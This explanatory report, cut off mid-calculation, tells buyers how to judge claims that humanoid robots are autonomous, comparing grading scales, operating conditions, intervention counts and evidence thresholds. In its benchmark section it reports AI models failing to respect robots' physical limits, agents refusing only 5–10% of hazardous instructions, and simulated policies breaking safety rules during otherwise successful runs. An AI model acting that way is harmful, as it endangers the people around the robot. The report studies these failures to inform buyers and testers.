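# Grading the autonomy of humanoid robots: what a buyer should ask and how the answers can be checked

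## What does it mean to call a humanoid robot autonomous?

A humanoid robot has roughly the human body plan: a torso, two arms, a head with cameras and usually two legs. Factories, hospitals and homes already suit human bodies, so a robot of that shape can in theory use the same stairs, shelves and tools without changes to the building. Some makers put the torso on wheels instead, and companies disagree about whether these robots count as humanoids. Unitree, a large Chinese maker, thinks they don't and objects to its rival AgiBot including wheeled models in its totals, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

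Makers like to call humanoid robots autonomous. In everyday speech, the word means that a machine acts without a person telling it what to do at each moment. But a seller can stretch it to cover a robot that repeats movements a programmer wrote out in advance, one that a person steers remotely through a headset, and one that hears a single spoken sentence and works out the rest. A video of the finished job will look much the same in all three cases.

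### Three layers and a dishwasher

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, wrote *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* in July 2026 for people who draft laws. The paper offers a useful way to break down autonomy, starting with three layers of control, from smallest to largest: motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement, such as turning a wrist. An action is a sequence of motions that gets something done, such as picking up a plate. A task is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as loading the dishwasher.

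Picture a robot with that instruction in front of a sink holding six plates, four mugs and a bread knife.

- Action planning settles which item to take and in what order: plates into the lower rack, then mugs into the upper one, and the knife last or not at all.
- Motion planning turns "pick up the plate" into movements. The hand has to go around the tap, arrive with its fingers on either side of the rim, and change course when the plate slides on wet steel.
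- Motion control carries out each movement. It feeds the motors enough current to bring the elbow to the planned angle even though the plate is dragging it down.

Software nearly always handles motion control, since nobody can manage dozens of motors by hand. A person can do either layer of the planning, in advance or live. The foundation sorts control systems into three classes by how much of the planning the software does.

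| How the plates get into the rack | Action planning | Motion planning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot replays fixed movements | Programmer, in advance | Programmer, in advance | Non-autonomous |
| A distant person steers the arms | Person, live | Person, live | Non-autonomous |
| The robot follows a fixed order of steps but finds and grips each item by camera | Programmer, in advance | Software | Low-autonomy |
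| The robot hears "load the dishwasher" and does the rest | Software | Software | High-autonomy |

The scheme is good at showing the differences between robots that are all called "autonomous", but it gives buyers little guidance. It puts a robot replaying a recording in the same class as a robot under a stranger's live control, although a household would care a lot about the difference. The classes also don't measure quality. A robot that plans its own loading order is still high-autonomy if it breaks a third of the plates.

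A higher class doesn't necessarily mean a better product. Digit, a humanoid made by the US company Agility, lifts plastic boxes called totes from mobile robots onto conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Agility's fleet software coordinates the handoff and lets the site define the workflow. If people set the steps in advance, as that description suggests, the job is low-autonomy in the foundation's sense. This is probably an advantage in a warehouse, because the manager knows what the robot will attempt next, which no one could promise if the robot chose its own sequence of steps.

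The foundation also treats autonomy as a property of the control system, not the body, so the same robot can change class within an afternoon. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO, the home robot of the US company 1X, is meant to do basic chores alone, while a company employee in a VR headset steers it through unfamiliar ones. The change can also take weeks. The Swiss maker Embodied AI (2026) announced a factory robot named AIR that starts every job under a human operator. Its software learns from recordings of those runs until AIR can do the task itself, which the company says typically happens within a month. The operator stays on hand for anything new.

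### Learned policies, and why nobody can read them

Traditional robot software consists of rules that a programmer wrote, such as "if the force on the fingers passes a set limit, stop closing the hand." Anyone who reads that rule knows what the robot should do when the force passes the limit. By contrast, high-autonomy robots rely heavily on a learned control policy.

A control policy turns the robot's sensor readings into its next movement. In a learned policy, a neural network does this through a long series of calculations that use millions or billions of constants. A training program, not a programmer, sets these constants by repeatedly adjusting them until the network's output is close to the examples it has to match.

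Much current research on robots that handle objects centres on the vision-language-action model, or VLA. The research paper *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. Engineers collect demonstrations, each of which contains camera images, the robot's movements and an instruction that names the goal. The model learns to predict the movements from the images and the instruction. In use, it receives a live image and an instruction, and predicts what a demonstrator would have done next. The robot makes the predicted movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats until the robot completes the task or fails.

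These models come in two designs, which *VLAMotor* (2026) compares. A monolithic model takes in images, an instruction and the state of the robot's body, and outputs movements directly. A hierarchical model first uses a planner, typically a model that handles both images and text, to break a complex task into basic actions that the rest of the system executes.

This matters to a buyer because a person could in principle inspect a planner's list ("pick up plate, place in lower rack"), and object to it, before the robot moves. A monolithic model also has to load the plates in some order, but it need not record that order anywhere. The foundation's layers still describe what such a robot achieves, but they no longer correspond to parts that an inspector could examine separately.

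An expert with the complete source code would not get much further. The code is mostly instructions for multiplying numbers, and it can be identical for a network that stacks plates and one that drops them. The behaviour comes from the constants, which contain no readable rule such as "never lift a knife by the blade". To find out what the policy does with knives, somebody has to test it with wet knives, dry knives and a knife half hidden under a plate, in daylight and under a weak bulb, and count the successes and failures. Even a good result only covers situations like the ones in the test. A black-handled knife on a black worktop may resemble nothing in the demonstrations, and the network will still output a movement because it has no other kind of output.

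Engineers can limit what a policy does with a separate, hand-written program that caps the robot's speed or keeps its hands out of a forbidden area. An inspector can read that program. So it is worth asking a maker which of its promises rest on readable rules and which rest on test counts, because the two kinds need different evidence.

### Words for the edges of a task

Operating conditions are the places, objects, people, light, floors and tasks for which the maker says the robot may act alone. People who work on self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. For the dishwasher task, they might be ceramic plates and mugs, a particular model of dishwasher, the ceiling light on, a dry floor and no child in the room. A buyer learns almost nothing from a claim of autonomy that doesn't state its operating conditions. If the conditions are very narrow, the claim may be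 true but the robot still useless to a family that also needs it to handle wine glasses.

An intervention is any moment when a person has to correct, rescue, restart or steer the robot. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by hours worked or tasks attempted, and the choice of divisor can make the same performance look very different. Suppose a robot loads ten dishwashers with twenty items each in five hours, and a person steps in six times, each time over a single item. That is 1.2 interventions an hour, or 3% of items, so a seller could say that the robot handled 97% of the items alone. But if each intervention fell in a different load, the robot finished only four of the ten loads without help.

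Agility reports about 98% accuracy for Digit "while on-task" at GXO, but that phrase doesn't specify how much of the shift counts as on task. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's reading of Agility's public papers, says that nobody publishes the share of tasks that need a person. The blog is a weak authority, but that share is the figure that matters for judging autonomy.

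A fallback is what the robot does when it cannot continue the task as planned. It might put a plate back in the sink and try again, skip the plate, or call for a person. A safe state is a condition the robot can hold without endangering anyone, such as sitting with its load put down. A fallback doesn't always end in a safe state. For example, a robot that calls for help and waits on two legs with a bread knife in its hand has carried out its fallback, but it could still injure someone walking past.

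### Why the problem is harder for humanoids

Humanoid robots need more careful questions than robot arms and robot vacuum cleaners, which have worked with little supervision for years. One reason is that a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so a failure or a power cut can make it fall. A vacuum cleaner that fails stops where it is, and when an industrial arm loses power, brakes in many designs hold the joints in place. Switching off either of these machines therefore leaves it in a fairly safe state.

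*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), produced by a group at the engineering association IEEE, lists the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg, and most humanoids as having hard shells. The group warns that a falling robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. It also finds that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Wheels remove much of the danger of falling, and Embodied AI cites stability as a reason for putting AIR on wheels.

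Another reason is contact, because a humanoid's job is to take hold of things. A robot vacuum cleaner mostly steers around objects, and conventional industrial arms work inside guarded cells. Collaborative arms, which work near people, have to avoid contact and limit their force if it happens anyway. Prather and Keller expect later humanoids to hold people as well, for example to help someone out of bed, which the standard for collaborative robots doesn't cover. Francesco Stella, who runs Embodied AI, has a robot to sell, but his comparison with chatbots seems right. A person can reject a chatbot's bad sentence before acting on it, but a robot's bad movement has already happened by the time anyone can reject it.

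Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot still need protective barriers around them, but the company designed the coming Digit 5 to operate without them, according to *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026). A robot's safety record behind barriers is weak evidence of how safe it would be in an open aisle.

A buyer can judge a paint-spraying arm on paint spraying, but makers sell humanoids as general-purpose machines, and competence at one chore, such as folding towels, proves little about another, such as carrying soup. Buyers therefore need to check the claim of autonomy task by task, though the human shape makes people less inclined to do so. Prather and Keller warn that a lifelike form invites overtrust because people expect the machine to understand far more than it does.

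### The market at the end of 2026

Makers now ship humanoids by the tens of thousands, though few of the machines do factory or household work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimated shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. Over 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. The firm's nine-month total passed 38,000, and it considers factory and warehouse use still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), published in December. Smart Analytics Global, a rival firm, estimated 19,100 for the first half, 97% of them Chinese, and assigned more than 70% to industrial and commercial use, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report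 says* (2026). "Commercial" may well include robots that greet visitors. UBTech of China and Agility sell to factories and warehouses. 1X sells its NEO robot to homes for $20,000, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), a small trade site's guide, still listed no confirmed customer delivery at the end of November. The best available figure for humanoids actually at work is a guess by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot. He told Bloomberg that about 20,000 were put in place in 2025 and only a few thousand did real work, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*. Company filings are more reliable. Agility reported net sales of $1.8 million for 2025 and Digit robots at nine customer sites, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). But the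 parts maker Schaeffler says three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility's slides list eight, according to Nexithon Technologies.

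## Can one number grade a robot's autonomy?

In 2014, SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued J3016, a six-level scale for the autonomy of cars. Several groups have since drawn up numbered scales for robots, so a buyer may well find "level 3" in a humanoid's brochure. These scales measure very different things, so whether the number helps the buyer depends on what it measures.

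The idea of grading autonomy is older than J3016, the scale for cars. Sheridan and Verplank wrote at MIT in 1978 about how people and computers could share control of undersea machines, and Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed a framework of autonomy levels for robots in 2014. But the recent Chinese and German scales for humanoids borrow from J3016 instead.

### Six levels for one task

J3016 starts from a fixed list of what driving involves, which SAE calls the dynamic driving task. The equivalent ISO text, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The level then depends on who does the driving, who takes over when the system cannot continue, and whether the system works only in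 stated conditions. The table below follows SAE International's *J3016* (2018). The current edition kept the same basic framework, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021).

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over | Only in stated conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | Person, while the system either steers or controls speed | Person | Yes |
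| 2 | System steers and controls speed, person watches the road | Person | Yes |
| 3 | System | Person, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | No |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most. Suppose a car driving itself through a traffic jam comes to a crash. At level 3 it can prompt the person in the driving seat to steer around the wreck, and that person has to be ready to do so. At level 4 nobody has to respond. If an essential part fails, the car might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help. A car that can park itself on only some roads stays at level 3, because somebody still has to be ready.

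SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the level by the role that the design gives to each party, not by how well the car drives. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control therefore still counts as the driver. The manufacturer decides the level, which applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so the same car can be at level 4 on the motorway and level 0 in the next village.

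SAE International acknowledges that J3016 combines roles and conditions to keep the scale simple. Below level 5, an accurate description therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology.

The J3016 scheme works for cars because they all share the same driving subtasks, and a car can usually handle a failure by stopping out of traffic. Humanoids have no common set of subtasks, because chores like carrying soup and folding towels have so little in common. No single way of stopping suits every job either, since a robot with a patient half out of bed cannot simply halt. J3016 also leaves the choice of destination to people, whereas a robot told to "tidy the kitchen" has to decide what counts as rubbish, and that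 decision is a large part of its autonomy.

A maker that followed J3016 strictly would give a home robot a separate level and set of operating conditions for each chore. To give the whole robot one number, the maker would have to pick a chore on which the robot rates highly or combine the levels across chores.

SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE's J3016 standard calls a system that depends on such help "cooperative", a term that would also suit NEO, which has remote operators.

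### Many abilities in one level

In May 2025, the China Institute of Electronics released a standard for grading the intelligence of humanoid robots. According to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025), it covers four areas: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution and performance, and collaboration and interaction. The standard has 22 primary indicators, five levels (L1 to L5) and a general safety baseline, and it matches typical uses to the framework. Companies can use it for "capability declarations", which suggests that a maker may grade its own robot.

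The meaning of an L3 rating depends on how the results in the four areas are combined into one level, and China Daily does not give a rule for that. If a robot scores 4 for perception, decisions and execution but 1 for collaboration with people, its average is 3.25, which rounds to L3, but it is an L1 if the weakest area sets the level. The robot might suit a factory that keeps people away from its robots, but a nursing home should turn it down at either level. Anyone offered an L3 robot should ask for the four separate results.

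An academic proposal has the same difficulty. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, grade robots from IR-L0 to IR-L4 on autonomy, task handling, adaptability to surroundings and social understanding, and assume that all four rise together. IR-L3 combines conditional autonomy and multitasking with emotional intelligence, their example of which is a care robot that notices a change of mood in an elderly person's voice and face. But a robot that unloads lorries all night without help and can't recognise facial expressions doesn't fit any of the five levels.

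The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis takes a different approach and ranks kinds of work. In Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, the levels are:

- Level 0: movements that a programmer scripted in full
- Level 1: picking items out of a jumble from a fixed position
- Level 2: finding a way through unfamiliar places
- Level 3: basic, low-skill handling jobs, such as those in kitchens, laundries and logistics
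- Level 4: delicate work that depends on a sense of force, such as starting a screw on its thread

A type of work counts only once robots do it reliably and fast enough to justify their cost. In July 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues placed level 3 in early pilots and level 4 in research.

An investor can use this scale to follow the industry's progress, but it indicates little about how much supervision a robot needs. Some factories run without workers or lights, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues place them at level 0 because their robots only repeat what a programmer wrote. A level 3 laundry robot may need someone to watch it handle every towel. A buyer who assumes that a higher level means less help could therefore choose the robot that needs more.

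### Separate grades for separate abilities

The *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, avoids some of this blending by grading narrow capabilities, such as path planning or force sensing, separately. Each gets a level from 0 (absent) to 4 (highly autonomous and at least comparable to humans). The capabilities are grouped into four areas: mobility, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security.

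The institute also grades jobs on the same scale. Loading a truck requires the highest levels of manipulation, cognition and safety, while operating a machine requires lower levels because the process is more structured. A buyer can therefore compare a job's grades with a robot's and see where the robot falls short.

Fraunhofer staff tried the tool on the G1, a humanoid from Unitree. They found considerable progress in areas such as mobility, but also a significant need for development before the robot fully meets industrial requirements. The institute's announcement contains no scores, so buyers cannot use it to rank the G1 against a rival. The top level also combines autonomy with better-than-human performance, though a robot can have one without the other. For example, a scripted welding arm may place a weld better than any person can, yet have no autonomy.

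In the IEEE group's report, Prather and Keller warn that a single scale inherently limits how general and useful a classification can be, and they offer about a dozen example features to grade separately. For locomotion, a robot bolted to the floor is at level 0, one that stays upright when switched off at level 1, one that must balance actively at level 2, one that can take steps at level 3, and one that can also use a handrail at level 4. Interaction complexity depends on who is around the robot. At level 0 a barrier keeps everyone out, at level 2 the robot is around trained workers, at level 3 untrained people, and at level 4 children, patients or elderly people.

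A higher level on these features isn't always better. For example, a robot at level 4 for learning is much harder to inspect than one at level 0, because everything it does is governed by a policy that keeps learning rather than by explicit code. The group also recommends classifying all robots by the same features instead of creating a separate scheme for humanoids, a word it declines to define. Its levels are only examples for a future standards committee, so no maker can yet claim to comply with them.

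### Grading a permission

All these scales grade a robot or its work. A proposal named Levels of Earned Autonomy, or LEA, grades what a site allows the robot to do. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe it as a system of grants, each of which covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same machine can hold several grants at once, with different levels of autonomy. Three of the classes in a grant are:

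| Autonomy | Contact with people | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| A0: a person steers remotely | C0: none | E0: controlled industrial site |
| A1: assisted execution | C1: proximity and interaction | E1: certified institution |
| A2: supervised task autonomy | C2: physical assistance | E2: private household |
| A3: conditional autonomy | C3: clinical and bodily procedures | |
| A4: limited high autonomy | | |
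| A5: open autonomy | | |

The classes constrain each other. A robot that physically assists people can reach A2 at most, with live supervision, and one involved in clinical procedures can reach only A1. No robot can qualify for A5, because Eide and Holt think the available evidence cannot support autonomy without supervision or limits. Evidence also doesn't carry over to a higher environment class, so even a robot with a perfect record in a care home needs new evidence for a private flat. LEA also sets thresholds for earning a grant and further caps for robots that keep learning.

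The caps on contact are the most debatable part of LEA. A bad lift can break a hip, and a person in the room can notice pain or confusion that a robot misses, so compulsory supervision is a sensible starting point. But LEA has no provision for changing the caps in light of evidence. Even if years of records showed that a robot lifted patients more safely than tired night staff, someone would still have to watch it. Eide and Holt base the caps on a 2022 paper by Saplacan and Tørresen about older people's perceptions of social robots, and perceptions are weak grounds for a permanent limit on physical work.

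The proposal also comes from an interested party. Wybe Labs, which proposed LEA, also proposes a robot certification scheme whose results would limit what LEA allows. *ARC* is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it acknowledges that neither scheme is an adopted standard or has legal recognition. The company set 30 November 2026 as the deadline for comments on LEA.

The distinction between capability and permission is sound whatever happens to LEA. Capability is what a robot can do, and permission is what somebody with authority over a place lets it do there. In Eide and Holt's example, a care home resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot may well be able to fetch the pen and hold it out, but it should refuse politely, call a nurse and record the exchange, because giving medication is outside its permission.

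Buyers also need to know about reliability, meaning how often the robot succeeds at what it can do. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, about 40% of failed picks by early warehouse robot arms needed a person, who took around six minutes on average to restart the line. At those rates, an arm that succeeds 99% of the time would fail 100 times in 10,000 picks and stop the line for a total of four hours. An arm that succeeds 99.99% of the time would fail once, for an expected stoppage of under three minutes. A scale of roles like J3016 would give both arms the same level.

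If a robot uses a learned policy, its capability varies from site to site, as its permission does, so a capability grade needs to state operating conditions too. Eide and Holt treat capability as fixed and only permission as varying by site. They also write that a robot at A0 can cause harm only when its human operator does, which overlooks that a two-legged robot can fall on someone while the operator is doing everything right.

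### One robot in a fenced aisle

A hypothetical two-legged humanoid moves bins from shelves to a conveyor in a warehouse. A fence keeps people out of its aisle. The robot finds the bins by camera, and if it gets stuck, it puts its bin down, sits and waits for a worker. The warehouse is new to humanoids, so a supervisor watches the whole shift on a screen. The table shows reasonable grades on three scales, first for this setup and then after the warehouse removes the fence and lets trained staff walk through the aisle.

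| Scale | With the fence | Without the fence |
|---|---|---|
| J3016, adapted from cars | Level 4 | Level 4 or 3 |
| SemiAnalysis | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| LEA | A2, C0, E0 | A2, C1, E0, if the site authorises it |

By J3016's logic, the robot is level 4 because it does the whole job within its conditions and reaches a safe state without help. The airport shuttle gets level 4 in the same way, and in both cases a barrier makes the job much easier. Without the fence, the robot's grade depends on what the maker declares. It stays at level 4 if the robot can deal with a person stepping into its path, but drops to level 3 if a worker has to be ready to take over. The brochure could therefore list level 4 both with and without the fence, although the job is much harder without it.

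SemiAnalysis ranks robots by the type of work they do, so a robot that moves bins is at level 3, low-skill handling, with or without a fence. That level applies only if the robot works fast and reliably enough to pay for itself. If it only replayed fixed movements, it would be at level 0.

LEA is at A2 because the warehouse has chosen to keep a supervisor watching while it collects evidence. The warehouse could later raise the grant to A3 without changing the robot. When the warehouse removes the fence, the contact class will rise from C0 to C1. Eide and Holt don't let evidence from one environment class count in a higher one, but they give no matching rule for contact, so the warehouse would have to decide whether the hours behind the fence still count. They shouldn't count for much, since nobody walked in front of the robot during them.

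A salesperson could truthfully describe this robot as level 4, level 3 or supervised. The IEEE group's features would be more informative about the fence, because interaction complexity rises from 0 to 2 when trained staff enter the aisle, while the grades for locomotion and manipulation stay the same. The warehouse manager can see from these grades what has changed and what needs new evidence.

### What a single number is good for

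The argument for a single number is that buyers can use it to compare products and regulators can refer to it. J3016's history gives this some support. The scale initially worked by giving engineers common terms, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). The chair of the committee responsible for J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the scale is a convention that could have been different, but that without it people "couldn't even be having these arguments".

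Government and industry both adopted the levels. The US Department of Transportation used them in its federal policy on automated vehicles, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In a statement to a US Senate committee, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association defined autonomous vehicles as those capable of levels 4 and 5. Some state laws set the threshold at roughly level 3, according to SAE International. Because both definitions refer to numbered levels, readers can see that the association and those states mean different things by "autonomous".

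The levels can serve this purpose in law because the boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends only on whether a person has to be ready to take over. SAE didn't design them as legal rules, and an early summary of the scale, *Automated driving*, describes them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". A robot scale could offer regulators a similar boundary if it dealt only with the human role in one task. A number that blends perception, balance and conversation would be much less useful, because a regulator couldn't tell which of them a robot lacked.

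The case for a single number is weaker when it is used for comparison. Even for cars, the shuttle on its enclosed course outranks the level 3 car that copes with rain and traffic. An average can also hide a low score from a buyer. Eide and Holt give the example of an invented care home robot that scores 857 overall in their proposed certification scheme. But its score for handling unfamiliar situations is 720, below the minimum of 750 that they set for the example, so it doesn't pass outright.

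Separate grades also have a drawback, because few families will read a dozen of them before buying a robot. Fraunhofer's practice of grading the job suggests a solution. The buyer, or someone acting for the buyer, sets the minimum grade the job requires in each category and checks whether the robot meets all of them. The result is a yes or no, and excellent walking can't make up for a safety grade below the minimum.

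The buyer therefore needs a grade profile, which is a set of separate grades, one for each question, given to one robot with one software version for one task at one site. A new task, site or software version can change the answers, so the profile has to be that specific. It cannot show which robot is best in general, and a warehouse comparing four models for three jobs would need twelve profiles.

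## When does the robot act alone, and what shows that it can?

A grade profile starts with what the robot does without a person. To support a claim of autonomy, the maker has to state the operating conditions precisely enough for somebody to prove the claim wrong. Somebody then has to count what happens when the robot works in those conditions.

### Writing operating conditions

Nobody can test a claim that a robot "works in normal hospital environments", because the maker can blame any failure on something abnormal. The table shows more useful wording, with invented numbers, for an imaginary humanoid that carries clean linen from a hospital store room to a trolley.

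| Condition | Wording | What detects a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move closed linen bags from the shelf to the trolley | Job list in the robot's software |
| Objects | Dry cloth bags with two handles, 30 to 60 cm wide | Camera |
| Load | At most 8 kg, with both arms above 4 kg | Force sensors in the arms |
| Floor | Level, dry vinyl | Cleaning staff |
| Light | At least 200 lux at the shelf | Light sensor |
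| People | Trained staff only, nobody within 2 m while the robot moves | Locked door for training, laser scanner for distance |
| Speed | At most 0.8 m per second | Speed limiter |
| Software | Version 4.2, with learning switched off | Version log |

The third column matters because a limit has no effect unless something detects that the robot has passed it. A force sensor can weigh a bag, but a camera may miss clear water on a vinyl floor, so this hospital relies on its cleaners to pause the robot. The robot's autonomy depends partly on the cleaners, and the conditions should include their role.

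*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) offers a helpful checklist for the robot's body and the objects it handles. It covers payload, the shape and material of the hand, the permitted working area, fragile or liquid objects, temperature, jobs that need two arms, and rules such as keeping things sterile. The buyer still has to add the floor, the lighting and the people around the robot to this list.

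Kolhar (2026) warns in *We know how to build smarter robots* that robots trained by imitation struggle with small changes, such as a different floor texture or an object at an unfamiliar angle. Kolhar tests robots at Figure, a US humanoid maker, but wrote in a personal capacity. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs on the robot itself, has a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside its training data.

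Kolhar recommends testing the robot beyond the limits of what it learned. For the linen robot, that means trying a 7.5 kg bag and a 9 kg one, which it should refuse. Conditions also interact, so a robot that copes with dim light and shiny bags separately may fail when they occur together. The eight conditions in the table form 28 pairs, which are much easier to test than all 256 combinations of met and unmet conditions.

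The maker also has to state what the robot does when a condition is no longer met. The robot should decline a job that is outside the conditions from the start, and it needs a fallback if something changes halfway through. LEA, Eide and Holt's proposal for site-by-site permissions, sets out a sequence for this: secure whatever the robot is holding, announce what is happening, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. A tester can check each step with a stopwatch, for instance by walking towards the robot while it holds a bag.

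### Does the robot recognise its own limits?

Some makers now use a general AI model to decide whether a request is within the robot's limits. Jindal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, used the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark to test how well such models do this. Two of its three parts use written scenarios and short generated videos based on US hospital injury reports.

The third part covers the robot's physical limits. The model receives a rule, for example that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model then gets a generated picture and must point to the objects the robot may lift. If any point lands on an object that breaks the rule, the answer counts as a violation. Human raters checked the 164 pairs of rules and pictures in this part.

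The leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the type of injury risk in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. But violation rates for the limits of the robot's body ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and Jindal and colleagues state that no major model got below 30%. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper were the hardest to follow. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because a robot often needs a model that can run on board.

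These figures are not accident rates, because every picture contains at least one forbidden object and Jindal and colleagues chose scenes that would put the rules under stress. Most bags in a real linen store would be light enough. The test also left out slipping grips and faulty sensors, since no robot moved. The result is still a good reason to enforce a weight limit with a force sensor and a few lines of readable code, which can do so more dependably than a model judging by sight.

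Eide and Holt cite the result as evidence that leading models fail at cases like their example of a care home resident who asks for insulin. The result doesn't support this, because the body-limit test is about what a robot can physically handle, not who has the authority to give medication.

Training can reduce the violations. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 extra examples, which taught it to list every object and check each against the rule before answering. It then had the lowest violation rate of the models compared. The examples were created the same way as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of limits.

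Google DeepMind released a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a planning model that supervises a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the test measures in the supervising model:

- refusing tasks that break the operating limits
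- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping the movement model away from tasks it probably cannot do
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model beat its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It also reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. These results are much closer to what a buyer needs than results on pointing at pictures, because they all concern what happens at the edge of the operating conditions. But Google wrote the tests as well as the model, and a hospital cannot tell from a ranking how often the model misses somebody. Google DeepMind itself cautions, in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*,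 that its stop for approaching people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Earlier models often failed to refuse hazardous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in simulated homes in which AI agents rejected only 5–10% of such instructions. Most benchmarks of this kind use household simulators, so a good score would not show how a robot behaves in a real home.

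### What to count

Besides the intervention rate, given here per 100 hours worked, two other figures describe how well a robot works alone. The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The average time between interventions is hours worked divided by the number of interventions. It is the inverse of the hourly intervention rate, so both give the same information.

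All three depend on what the maker leaves out. Suppose the linen robot works 40 hours in a week and needs help 20 times. Ward staff step in eight times, a remote operator takes over nine times, and somebody restarts it three times.

| What the maker counts | Interventions | Hours | Rate per 100 hours | Average time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 40 | 50 | 2 hours |
| No restarts | 17 | 40 | 42.5 | 2 hours 21 minutes |
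| No restarts or remote help | 8 | 40 | 20 | 5 hours |
| The same, best shift only | 0 | 8 | 0 | None recorded |

Remote help is the easiest kind of help to hide, because nobody on the ward sees it. If a nurse has to walk to the store room and press a button to restart the robot, it is not working alone, even if the restart seems like a technical detail.

The choice of objects affects the success rate in a similar way. Say the robot attempts 400 bags and fails on 40 of them, a success rate of 90%. If 50 of the bags were overfilled and accounted for 30 of the failures, leaving them out raises the rate to 97%. Leaving them out is fair if the operating conditions excluded overfilled bags before the test, but misleading if the maker excluded them after seeing the results.

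A robot can also complete a task unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks whether simulated robots break safety rules while doing a task. On tabletop tasks, control policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A maker could therefore report a 90% success rate that includes many unsafe runs. A run that breaks a safety rule should count as a failure even if the robot completes the task.

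Someone also has to decide what counts as finishing a task, and any report from the robot that it has finished needs checking. Hansen and Xu tested whether their model could sort video frames into five bands of progress, from barely started to nearly finished. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, which they report as better than competing models. It identified when a particular event happened with 91.3% accuracy. If a maker's success rate comes from the robot's software, a person should check a sample of the results.

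### How many clean hours are enough?

Eide and Holt propose numbers for these measures. In their example, a robot that works among residents in a care home must complete at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site before it can move from live supervision to conditional autonomy. Over those hours it may have at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which is one in 400 hours.

Four hundred hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts, is too little to show that the robot meets the limit, because a robot with a worse underlying rate could go that long without an intervention by chance. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the number expected over the whole period. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3. So after 400 hours without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by 400, or 0.75 per 100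 hours, which is three times LEA's limit.

The robot needs about 1,200 hours without any intervention to bring the upper bound down to 0.25 per 100 hours. If it has one intervention, which LEA allows, the upper bound after 400 hours is about 1.2 per 100 hours, and the robot needs roughly 1,900 hours in total to bring it down to 0.25.

The same formula gives a robot's chance of passing LEA's test for intervention rate, meaning no more than one intervention in exactly 400 hours.

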